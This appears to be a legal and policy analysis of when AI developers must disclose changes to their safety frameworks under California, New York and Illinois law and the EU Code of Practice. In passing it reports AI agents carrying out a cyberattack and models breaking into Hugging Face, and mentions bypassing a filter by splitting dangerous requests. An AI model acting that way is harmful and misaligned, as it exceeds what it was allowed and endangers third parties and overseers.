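The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". Amendments to SB 53 reduced that limit from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have limited the penalty for a first violation to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing.

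New York's Act and section 25 of Illinois's engrossed bill both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. All three state laws use the phrase "compliant document", so a developer that publishes its new framework on time but omits the justification also risks a penalty.

A developer that publishes on day 45 has only a weak argument that it did not fail to publish, because the duty is to publish within 30 days. But penalties depend on severity, so a short delay would probably lead to a smaller one. It is less clear whether the penalty grows with time. None of the three laws imposes a daily penalty for a late framework, so a developer that is a year late with a change may have committed only one violation, with a penalty limit of $1 million in each state. An attorney general could try to count two violations by treating the framework and the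 justification as separate documents. In New York and Illinois, a developer that doesn't file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day, and the agency that administers the law can impose this penalty itself after a hearing.

Each state enforces its own law, so once all three rules apply, one late publication could cost a developer up to $3 million if it is a first violation in New York and Illinois. That is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company with a strong commercial reason to delay disclosing a change, though the publicity of a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

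Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois also state that their laws create no private right of action, so a customer, competitor or researcher who relied on an outdated framework can't sue a developer for breaking the 30-day rule. New York's Act and the engrossed Illinois bill both preserve rights and remedies under other laws. A customer misled by an outdated framework might therefore have a claim under consumer protection or contract law, but would have to prove more than the missed deadline.

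## Notifying the EU AI Office of a changed framework

Under the EU Code, a developer must show a changed framework to the EU AI Office within days but may never have to make it public. The rules are in the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

### From confirmation to notification

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to describe in its framework how it will update the framework and how it determines that an update is confirmed. Under the glossary, an update is confirmed when it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The signatory then has five business days under Measure 1.4 to give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version, with its changelog.

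Each developer sets its own governance procedures, so it largely decides which event starts the five days. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treats an updated framework as complete once the safety team has reviewed it, the management body has approved it, and the changelog records every change with a justification, a version number and a date. If the board approves a change on April 1 and staff finish the changelog on April 12, a developer with this procedure could count the five days from April 12.

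The AI Office could object that the glossary refers to approvals, and finishing a changelog isn't one. The developer would also gain little from a slow procedure. Until it confirms the update, the old text is still its framework, and Measure 1.2 commits it to implement that text, so following the new version early would mean departing from its own framework.

The five business days run from confirmation, even if the change takes effect later. Suppose a board gives its final approval on Thursday, April 1, 2027, to a change that takes effect on July 1. The AI Office must have access by Thursday, April 8, twelve weeks before the change takes effect. But if the change takes effect as soon as the board approves it, the AI Office may not learn of it until a week afterward. Either way, the Code doesn't require the developer to wait for the AI Office to receive or read the update. The glossary doesn't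 define a business day or specify whose public holidays count, which could move the deadline by a day or two.

Measure 1.4 contains no exception for redactions, but in reports on individual models, a signatory may redact what national security laws require it to withhold. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential material it receives, so the Office can't simply publish a framework that a developer has chosen not to publish.

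### The two-week rule

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model under Article 52(1) of the AI Act. That notification is due within two weeks after the model reaches the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will.

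A developer could confirm its framework 14 days before a launch and then take all five business days, normally seven calendar days, to send it to the AI Office. The AI Office would then receive the framework about a week before the launch, or later if there was a public holiday. The developer does not have to wait for a response, and the AI Office is not required to give one in that time.

For most models, the four-week deadline probably comes first. The two-week deadline comes first only if the launch is less than six weeks after the notification. Developers often know well before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a comment in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that four weeks after notification would usually fall before the end of training. If a developer launches its first such model 17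 weeks after the notification, the AI Office should have the framework at least 12 weeks before launch.

These calculations apply to a developer's first framework. The large developers already have frameworks, and the two-week rule probably does not cover updates to them. The rule is in the measure on creating a framework, and Measure 1.3, on updating one, has no equivalent. Measures 1.4 and 10.2 expressly mention updates, which suggests that the drafters named updates where they meant to cover them.

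The best counterargument is that the rule refers to "the model", so it applies again each time a developer places a new model on the market. The framework that matters for that launch is the one the developer will use, and a developer that confirmed it only the day before launch missed the two-week deadline. The recitals' call to interpret the Code in light of its purpose supports this reading.

But a developer could reply that it already had a confirmed framework and only updated it. The broader reading would also delay improvements. If a developer discovered ten days before a launch that its framework needed a stricter test, it would have to postpone either the launch or the update, even though Measure 1.3 requires it to update without undue delay after an assessment. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely to be right. It allows a developer to confirm a change the day before a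 launch and give the AI Office access several days after the launch.

Even under the broader reading, many releases would fall outside the two-week rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), revised after the final Code came out, quotes Commission guidelines on what counts as a new model. Under those guidelines, a provider's later development of a model from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) is part of the same model's lifecycle. So a developer that trains an existing model further and releases it under a new name may not be placing a new model on the market, in which case the rule would not apply again.

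### Reports on individual models

A signatory must also write a Model Report for each model and give the AI Office access to it by the time it places the model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how the developer decided to go ahead. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation.

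The measures on Model Reports don't require the developer to say which version of its framework it used or what has changed since its last launch. However, the framework contains the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the AI Office can compare the report's justification with the version it already has. If the two don't match, the developer has either changed its framework or not followed it.

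Some changes would be obvious from the report. If a developer has dropped the outside laboratory's test from its framework and used no other independent evaluator, Measure 7.4 requires it to explain why the Code's conditions for doing without one apply. If it has used a laboratory that belongs to its main investor, it must explain the choice. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its "subsidiaries or associates". The laboratory depends on the investor, so whether it counts as independent may depend on whether the investor is an associate, a word that the glossary doesn't define.

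A developer may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for the launch and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The explanation about outside evaluators can wait until the full report.

The Model Report also contains the Code's closest equivalent to advance notice. Under Measure 7.3, a developer must describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and any "new or materially updated" safeguards it plans for future versions. Weakening a filter is arguably a material update, but removing one fits that wording less well. Under the recitals, such plans are subject to change, so a developer isn't bound by them.

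The Code is stricter about changes to a model than about changes to a framework. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update and a full risk assessment before making the change available on the market.

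Removing a filter from a model already on the market probably counts as such a change, because the Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version. A developer could amend its framework, with immediate effect, to permit the removal. But if the filter was important to its justification, the developer could not release the unfiltered version until it had reassessed the risks. The AI Office might see the updated report only after the release, because the developer has five business days from confirming the update to provide it.

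For its most capable models, a signatory must provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip one if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

| Document | When the AI Office must have access |
|---|---|
| First framework | Five business days after confirmation, which must come at least two weeks before launch and within four weeks of the notification |
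| Updated framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after confirmation, with the same possible extension |

### When the public sees a change

Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and of updates to them, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary doesn't meet this test just because it would interest the public or help outsiders hold the developer to its promises.

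The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the developer makes the first judgment. A developer that raised a capability threshold could argue that its own staff and the AI Office can assess the risk without a public summary. The AI Office could answer that others also help reduce risks. For example, a company that builds a product on the model can't make up for a missing filter unless it knows the filter was removed. The recitals recognise the importance of cooperating with such companies, researchers and civil society. The AI Office's argument is convincing when the developer drops a safeguard that others rely on, but less so when it changes its internal review process.

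Even when publication is necessary, Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for it. The Code sets precise deadlines elsewhere, including between two and 15 days for initial reports of serious incidents, so the omission is probably deliberate. The AI Office could argue that a summary published too late to help anyone reduce a risk doesn't fulfil the measure, but the public would still have no fixed date for publication.

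California's 30-day rule fills much of this gap for signatories that are also large frontier developers, because Europeans can read the published framework too. A signatory that the state laws don't cover has to give the public the EU summary at most.

### From the third draft to the final Code

The drafters narrowed the publication duty in stages. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the third draft, released on March 11, 2025, added a condition limiting publication to what was necessary to assess and mitigate risks. Under that condition, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still committed signatories to publishing "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks". The final text refers instead to summarised versions of the framework and Model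 Reports.

METR's templates are only indirect evidence that the drafters dropped a duty to publish the framework itself between the third draft and the final Code. In the template for the third draft, the developer promises to publish "new or updated versions of our Framework", with redactions. In the template for the final Code, the developer promises only summaries "as necessary". But METR may have included more in the earlier template than the draft required.

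The third draft's commitments required signatories to notify the AI Office "regularly" of how they were implementing the Code, and to offer clarifications on request, including through interviews. The final chapter's measures on notification and documentation set a fixed deadline for sending framework updates to the AI Office, but they don't repeat the offer of interviews.

The third draft would also have given the AI Office an early assessment of each model. Under Measure II.9.2, developers would have submitted it four weeks after notifying the Commission, with forecasts of the model's capabilities and plans for reducing its risks. The comment in the German lobby register objected that an assessment submitted before training and testing were finished would be premature and misleading. The final Code dropped the assessment but kept the four-week period as the deadline for confirming the framework.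 The objection was reasonable, since early forecasts can be wrong, but the AI Office now gets a general account of the developer's methods at that stage and may not receive a detailed assessment of the model until launch.

### What the AI Office can do about a change

Developers don't need the AI Office's approval for a framework or an update. The Code gives it no power to veto one, so a developer that has given the office access can go ahead even if the office objects.

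If the AI Office has concerns about a change, it can start by asking the developer questions. The changelog should already explain why the developer made the change, and under Measure 10.1 the AI Office can request records of the key decisions behind it. If the developer doesn't cooperate, the Commission can formally request documents or information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model, either to judge compliance when that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks.

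The Commission's strongest powers apply to models rather than frameworks. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission uses these powers, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to adopt safeguards during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding, and the developer could not then escape it by editing its framework. The Commission is unlikely to complete these steps in the week that the two-week rule may leave before a launch.

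Fines under the AI Act can be much larger than the penalties in the state laws. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the 3 percent limit is €300 million. But the Commission can't fine a signatory merely for missing the Code's five-business-day deadline. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that infringes the Act, doesn't properly answer a formal request for information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a required measure. A late notification might help prove an infringement, and it would weaken the developer's claim that it complies with the Act by following the Code. A signatory that answered a formal request by presenting an outdated framework as its current one would face a greater risk of a fine, because supplying misleading information is itself a ground for one.

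### Signatories and other developers

The AI Act doesn't require developers to have the kind of framework the Code describes. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. A developer that hasn't signed the Code can therefore loosen its internal safety policy without notifying anyone in the EU. But if the change leaves a risk unmitigated, the developer may be infringing Article 55, and the Commission has the same powers over it as over a signatory.

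Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that decline to sign the code of practice don't get the legal certainty that signatories do. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. That expectation has a basis in Article 101, which requires the Commission to take account of commitments under codes of practice when it sets fines. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

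The AI Office may still compare non-signatories with the Code. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. A non-signatory with no procedure for recording changes to its safety policy might struggle to show that it manages risks continuously. However, it could argue that it achieves the same result in another way, and it would have no five-day deadline.

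xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it has the same duties on frameworks and Model Reports as OpenAI or Google but must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Many of the 21 other signatories listed by the European Commission are smaller companies whose models may not pose systemic risk, and for them the safety chapter is optional. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list, so the AI Office can't rely on the Code to learn when any of the four changes its safety policy.

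The Commission's page on the Code still presents the July 2025 text and mentions no revision. According to Wolters Kluwer, the third draft envisaged a review every two years, so the first would fall in mid-2027. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a common reading of the two-week rule without waiting for a revision.

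## Acting on a changed framework before it is disclosed

A developer can probably loosen its framework on a Monday, launch a model under the looser version that Thursday, and disclose the change at the end of the month without breaking any of the timing rules. This is uncertain because the state laws require a developer to comply with its framework but don't specify whether that means the version on its website or the version it most recently adopted.

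### A launch in March 2027

Suppose a developer's framework requires that, before each release, an outside laboratory test the filter that blocks dangerous requests. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the board drops this requirement with immediate effect. On Thursday, March 4, the developer launches a new model in the United States and the EU without the outside test. The developer has signed the EU Code and is a large frontier developer under the laws of California and New York. Illinois won't require it to have a framework until 2028.

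| Date | What happens | Who knows | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The board drops the outside test | Directors and some staff | Directors can reverse the decision, and employees can object |
| Thursday, March 4 | The developer launches the model and publishes its transparency report | Readers of the report can learn that no outsider tested the filter, but not necessarily that the framework has changed | Customers can decline to use the model, and regulators can ask questions |
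| Monday, March 8 | The AI Office must have access to the new framework and changelog | The AI Office | The AI Office can question the change, but the model is already on the market |
| Wednesday, March 31 | The developer must have published the new framework and a justification | Everyone | Attorneys general can investigate, and critics can press the developer to restore the test |

March 31 is a state holiday in California, so that state's deadline probably moves to April 1, but New York's doesn't.

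Before the launch, only insiders can object, because nobody else knows about the vote. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, California protects certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or specified colleagues, a list that does not include journalists. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk.

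Dropping a test doesn't in itself violate SB 53, and it may not create a danger that specific. But an employee who reasonably believes that the old text still binds the developer could report the launch as a violation, even if a court later disagreed. The National Law Review notes that large developers must also maintain an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Still, a report on March 2 is unlikely to stop a launch on March 4.

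The developer must also give the AI Office a Model Report on the day of the launch. If the AI Office accepts a delay, the full report can arrive as late as about March 25, but the interim version must explain whether and how independent evaluators influenced the decision to launch. The AI Office may therefore learn that no outsider tested the filter, then see the framework that allows this four days later.

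By March 31, the model has been on the market for 27 days. If customers can reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer can respond to criticism by arranging the test after all or withdrawing the model. If the developer has released the weights for download, it can't recall the copies other people have.

### Which version binds in the meantime

In the EU, the new text becomes the developer's framework once the developer confirms it through its own approval process, so the March 4 launch followed the framework in force.

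The state laws are less clear. California's law requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Neither provision specifies which version of the framework the developer must comply with, and New York's wording is almost the same.

On one reading, the published text binds the developer until it posts a new one on its website, so the March 4 launch is a violation. The main textual support is that "comply with" and "publish" share an object, so the framework a developer must follow is the one it must publish. A text that no outsider has seen arguably isn't that framework yet. This reading also fits the purpose of publication, because nobody could rely on the promises on a developer's website if a private vote could release the developer from them.

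The 30-day period would still have a use under the published-text reading. The developer could adopt the change on March 1, keep following the old text while it wrote the justification, and start following the new text once it had published the new text and the justification.

On the other reading, the new text binds the developer as soon as the developer adopts it, so the launch is lawful. The 30-day clause supports this reading because it requires a developer to publish "the modified frontier AI framework", which implies that the framework has already changed before publication. The definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" also supports it, because it doesn't mention publication.

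The rule on redactions also suggests that the binding text is not simply the version on the developer's website. A developer may withhold parts of its framework from the public, but presumably it must still comply with them, because otherwise it could escape a commitment by redacting it.

The published-text reading also has an odd result when a developer tightens its framework. If the board had added a second outside test on March 1, the developer could have skipped that test until it published the change. A court could avoid this by holding the developer to both the old text until publication and the new text from adoption, but nothing in the statutes suggests that a developer has two frameworks at once.

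The adopted-text reading fits the statute's words better and is more likely to prevail. A court would probably also hesitate to penalise a developer for applying a change before publishing it, because the legislature could easily have required publication first and didn't. But the attorney general would have a respectable case, since the adopted-text reading lets a developer privately release itself from a public promise. A cautious developer would follow the stricter of the two texts until it has published the new one.

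Both readings require the developer to change its framework before it departs from the old text. California's statute gives the developer 30 days to publish a change it has already made to the framework. The National Law Review's paraphrase, that a framework must be "updated within 30 days of any material change", could wrongly suggest that a developer may change its practices first and amend the document later. If the developer skips the outside test on March 4 and the board doesn't drop the requirement until March 10, the launch is a violation on either reading.

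No court or agency appears to have chosen between the readings as of early December 2026. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature refers to a developer's failure to comply with "its own AI framework", again without specifying which version.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the closest public comments, which come from a dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised OpenAI for not admitting that it had failed to follow its plan or update it "before the release". That suggests an update before the launch would have been enough, but he didn't address whether the update had to be public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that the law lets a company change its plan as needed as long as it communicates honestly about it. Both men were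 discussing wording that OpenAI called ambiguous, not an unpublished change, so their remarks are weak evidence of how they would read the law in the March example. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

### Silence and misleading statements

California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. It is unclear whether an outdated framework on a website counts as one. Someone who opens the page on March 10 reads that an outside laboratory tests every filter, which is no longer true. But the statement was true when the developer made it, and the 30-day clause gives the developer until March 31 to replace it. A court is unlikely to read a general ban as removing time that a specific clause allows. Leaving the old framework up is therefore probably lawful until the deadline,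 but much harder to defend after it.

New statements are riskier. If the developer announces on March 4 that it tested the model "as our published framework requires", the statement is false. "We complied with our framework" is literally true on the adopted-text reading but probably misleading, because readers can check only the old framework. The launch announcement could also mislead readers if it links to the old framework to explain how the developer tested the model, as could a salesperson who emails the old framework to a customer on March 15.

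Securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate one of the main federal rules against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. A developer that doesn't mention its testing on March 4 is closer to silence, but if it praises its framework without mentioning the change, that is closer to a half-truth.

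The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A spokesperson who hadn't heard about the March 1 vote might honestly tell a reporter that an outside laboratory had tested the filter. But the ban applies to the developer, whose board knew about the change, and a company that doesn't tell its spokespeople about such a change could hardly argue that their statements were reasonable. The exemption would be more useful to a developer whose lawyers had advised that the new text was already binding and that the developer could truthfully claim to comply. Even then, a court might ask why the developer hadn't mentioned the change.

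In the comments under the online explainer of SB 53, one reader guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a statement fell outside the exception. Another replied that saying nothing was probably safer still. That is good advice for a developer during the 30 days. The ban therefore gives the developer a reason not to discuss its testing until it has published the new text, which is bad for the public.

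The attorney general can also use other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The case concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so the case may not settle what SB 53 means.

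Under the unfair-competition law, the state doesn't have to prove that a business intended to deceive anyone, and a court can order the business to stop. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. An attorney general who wanted a developer to take down a misleading description of its testing might therefore prefer the unfair-competition law.

### What the transparency report can reveal

The transparency report is the only one of these documents that the developer must publish before March 31, and how much it reveals depends on the change.

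If a developer drops an outside test, readers can spot this relatively easily by comparing the report's account of third-party involvement with the framework on the developer's website.

A raised threshold is easier to hide. Suppose the published framework requires the filter for any model that at least doubles novices' success at certain laboratory tasks, but the board has privately raised the multiplier to three. If the new model scores 2.4 and the developer includes that figure in the report, readers can see that the published threshold would have required a filter. If the developer writes only that the model "did not reach our threshold", readers will assume that the score was below two, so the statement is probably misleading.

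The report may not show that the developer has redefined a term. For example, if "novice" now includes biology graduates, the report could accurately describe a trial with 200 novices, and readers would have no reason to suspect the change.

A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. But California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summary might mention the weaker safeguard, but it could arrive weeks after the deadline for publishing the changed framework.

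Developers can be specific in these reports. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* names the framework OpenAI applied and the risk level it assigned to the model in each category. Nolan reported that OpenAI also used this document to explain how it read the disputed wording in its framework. A developer could announce a framework change in such a report. That would greatly reduce the risk of misleading anyone, but the developer would still have to publish the modified framework by the deadline.

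When a report doesn't match the published framework, an outsider can't immediately tell whether the developer broke its framework or changed it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes an allegation that began with such a mismatch. OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied. In the March example, waiting would help because the developer must publish any material change made by March 4 no later than Monday, April 5, as the 30th day is a Saturday. If the old framework is still on the website on April 6, such a change is no longer an innocent explanation for the mismatch.

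A developer that wants to keep its change quiet will have trouble writing the report's summary of "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework", because describing its steps under the new text reveals the change and writing as though the old text applied misleads readers. A vague summary avoids both problems but may not satisfy the duty to summarise. The simplest solution is to publish the new framework with the report.

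### A change made to avoid a breach

Suppose the framework still requires a filter for any model that at least doubles novices' success. On February 26, tests show that the new model multiplies their success by 2.4, and the filter won't be ready until April. On March 1, the board raises the threshold from doubling to tripling, and on March 4 the developer launches the model with no filter.

The developer breaks its framework on the published-text reading but not on the adopted-text reading. Even on the published-text reading, it could have complied by putting the new text on its website before the launch. Under either reading, a developer can abandon a commitment just when it is about to matter. Gallagher concludes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that current laws do not stop developers from weakening commitments that become inconvenient.

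That is slightly too strong, because the old framework may limit how the developer can change it. The state laws require a framework to describe how the developer updates it and what internal governance ensures that staff follow it. If the framework requires a safety committee to review every change to a threshold, and the board changes one without that review, the board has broken the framework by the way it amended it. This argument works on either reading, because the old text was in force when the board voted. But it depends on the procedure the developer wrote for itself, and a framework that lets the chief executive approve any change offers no such protection.

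The requirement to publish a justification limits the developer less. If it made the change because the filter was late, it can't truthfully attribute the change to new research. But it could write that it had "reassessed the appropriate level", which tells the public little and may be hard to prove misleading.

Preventing such changes would also have a drawback. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But a developer that couldn't raise its threshold from two to three might be tempted to find that its model scored 1.9 instead of 2.4. Outsiders can at least read and criticise a changed threshold once the developer publishes it, whereas they might never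 discover a biased test result.

The EU Code is stricter about the substance of the change. The late filter would probably oblige a signatory to assess its framework. The signatory can then move its threshold, but it must justify how the new one keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It may launch only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. It makes that determination itself, but has to defend its reasoning to a regulator that can see both thresholds and the model's test results.

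### A change made after a breach

Now suppose the developer launches the model on Thursday, February 25, without the outside test that its framework still requires. It realises its mistake two days later. On March 1, the board drops the requirement.

The developer still failed to comply with the framework in force on February 25, and nothing in the state laws lets a later amendment excuse that failure. The change may prevent further breaches, because on the adopted-text reading the developer can launch its next model without the test.

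The 30-day period makes the breach harder to detect. The state laws don't require a developer to publish the date it adopted a change. Suppose the developer publishes the new framework on March 19 without that date. A reader who assumes that it published on time can work out only that the board made the change between February 17 and March 19. The launch falls inside that period, so it might have been lawful. An attorney general could demand the board's minutes, but would first need a reason to suspect a breach. If the developer claimed that the change came before the launch, it would add a false statement to the original breach.

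The AI Office is better placed. The changelog must include the date of the change, so the Office can see that the launch came four days earlier. It can also request the developer's next framework assessment, which must record the lapse.

A serious failure is a good reason to revise a framework, so a developer that changes its framework after possibly breaching it isn't necessarily trying to excuse the breach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston thought the models seemed to have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before development can continue. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the document it publishes to satisfy SB 53.

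In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the threshold and accepted that it needed stronger safeguards. Outsiders could reasonably have worried beforehand that the rewrite would remove that threshold, and they could watch for this because OpenAI had announced the rewrite in advance. The 30-day rule would not have required that announcement.

### A change reversed within the 30 days

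A temporary change is the hardest to defend. On March 1, the board drops the requirement that an outside laboratory test every filter. The developer launches its model on March 4, and the board restores the original text on March 17. The framework on the website never changes, so anyone who checks it in April will still find the promise of outside testing.

Read literally, the 30-day clause still requires the developer to publish the loosened version by March 31 and the restored version by April 16, with a justification for each.

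A developer that ignores the duty could easily escape notice. The transparency report should show that no outsider tested the filter, but only a close reader would notice. In the EU, the developer must give the AI Office the loosened version by March 8 and the restored one by March 24, so the Office would know about both changes even if the public learned of neither.

This case also shows the main weakness of the adopted-text reading. If a private vote changes what binds the developer, the developer could suspend a commitment before each launch and restore it afterward. Its website would still show the strict framework, but the commitment would not apply at any launch, and the developer's only violations would be failing to publish the changes.

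An attorney general could resist this result without adopting the published-text reading. The laws define a framework as a set of "protocols", which suggests standing rules rather than permission for one launch. If the board's minutes show that it always intended to restore the test after March 4, the attorney general could argue that the board never modified the framework but only authorised a departure from it, which would make the launch a breach. That argument is persuasive for a planned suspension, but weaker if the board restored the test because employees objected or it had changed its mind.

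Restoring the old framework doesn't necessarily protect people from a model the developer has already launched. If the old framework requires an outside test "before release", the developer can argue that the requirement no longer applies because the model is already released. But if it requires a tested filter on every model in use, the developer must arrange the test or withdraw the model once the old framework is back in force.

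### Legitimate uses of the 30 days

The 30 days can also help a developer act responsibly. Suppose its staff discover that users can bypass the filter by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and the board immediately requires a stricter test for every model. If the developer had to publish the new framework and the reasons for the change first, it would either delay the stricter test or reveal the weakness before it had fixed the filter. With 30 days, it can apply the new rule at once, repair the filter, and then explain what happened. Redactions could protect some details, but attackers might learn where to look even from a heavily redacted notice.

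Writing a good justification also takes time. Staff may need to check that it matches the test results, decide what to redact, describe each redaction, and make sure it is consistent with the changelog they send to the AI Office. A rushed justification is more likely to be vague or to contain an error that the developer has to correct.

Neither use requires letting a developer launch a model under a looser framework that the public hasn't seen. A developer that adds a stricter test can usually comply with both the old and new versions. One that needs three weeks to explain why it dropped a test can keep running the test in the meantime.

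A developer sometimes has good reason to loosen its framework quickly. For example, the only laboratory that can run a required test might close a few days before the developer releases an urgent security fix for its model. If the framework has no emergency exception, the developer may have to change it before the release. It can publish the new text with a short justification on the day it makes the change, which makes the release lawful on either reading.

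## Checking from outside when developers changed and published their frameworks

An outsider can usually find out what a developer changed in its framework and roughly when it published the new text, but not when it adopted the change internally. The 30-day deadline in the state laws probably runs from adoption, so late publication is hard to prove. For at least four new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, Anthropic gave the same date for publication and taking effect. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, and in late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. No state appears to have penalised a developer for publishing a change late.

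### Which document to watch

Both companies have more than one document that could count as a framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says in a footnote to version 3.4 that it handles laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". It announced its California framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), 13 days before the law began to apply. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that no other major technology company had yet released such a plan, and quoted Anthropic's argument that under the law a company's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". At first, readers could not easily download the California framework or copy its text, which makes it harder to compare versions.

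OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, to explain how its practices align with that law and the EU Code. According to OpenAI, this document and the older Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", although the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. The Midas Project had relied on the Preparedness Framework when it accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53. It isn't clear whether the May document replaced or supplemented the Preparedness Framework for the purposes of SB 53.

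The easiest changes to follow are therefore in documents that the developers may say the 30-day rule doesn't cover. Anthropic could argue that editing its voluntary policy doesn't modify its "frontier AI framework". The attorney general could answer that the statute covers any documented protocols for catastrophic risks, whatever their title.

An outsider should follow both documents and note when only one of them changes. Anthropic might, for example, raise a threshold in its voluntary policy in July but still have the old, stricter threshold in its California framework in September. Only Anthropic could say whether it was keeping the old threshold for legal purposes or had missed the deadline for updating the California framework.

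### Dating and comparing versions

For each revision, an outsider needs the version number, the stated effective date, the actual publication date, the developer's justification and the date of the nearest model launch. Developers often print the version number and effective date on the cover, as Anthropic does.

The publication date is harder to establish. A dated entry on the developer's website is useful, but the developer may have written or edited it later. For example, the entry for version 2.1 on Anthropic's policy page is dated March 31, 2025, but it describes the version in the past tense ("reflected minor updates"), so Anthropic may have written it after that date.

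The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine provides independent evidence of when a framework changed. It stores dated copies of web pages, and anyone can use it to save a page. If it has the old framework on July 6 and the new one on July 10, the developer published the new one between those dates. If the archive rarely saves a page, the copies may be several weeks apart, which is too far to test a 30-day deadline. Someone who expects a launch can narrow the gap by saving copies every day. They also need to save the framework file itself as well as the page that links to it, because a developer can replace the file without changing its address.

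METR keeps a public list of developers' frameworks, and the Midas Project publishes a log of changes to AI companies' safety policies. Reports from automated trackers need checking. ConductAtlas (2026), which compares stored copies of web pages, reported on August 11 that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework, but the only difference from the July 21 copy was a link to another article. The tracker counted eight sentences in each copy, so it was evidently comparing the web page about the framework, not the framework itself. It could therefore have missed a real change to the framework.

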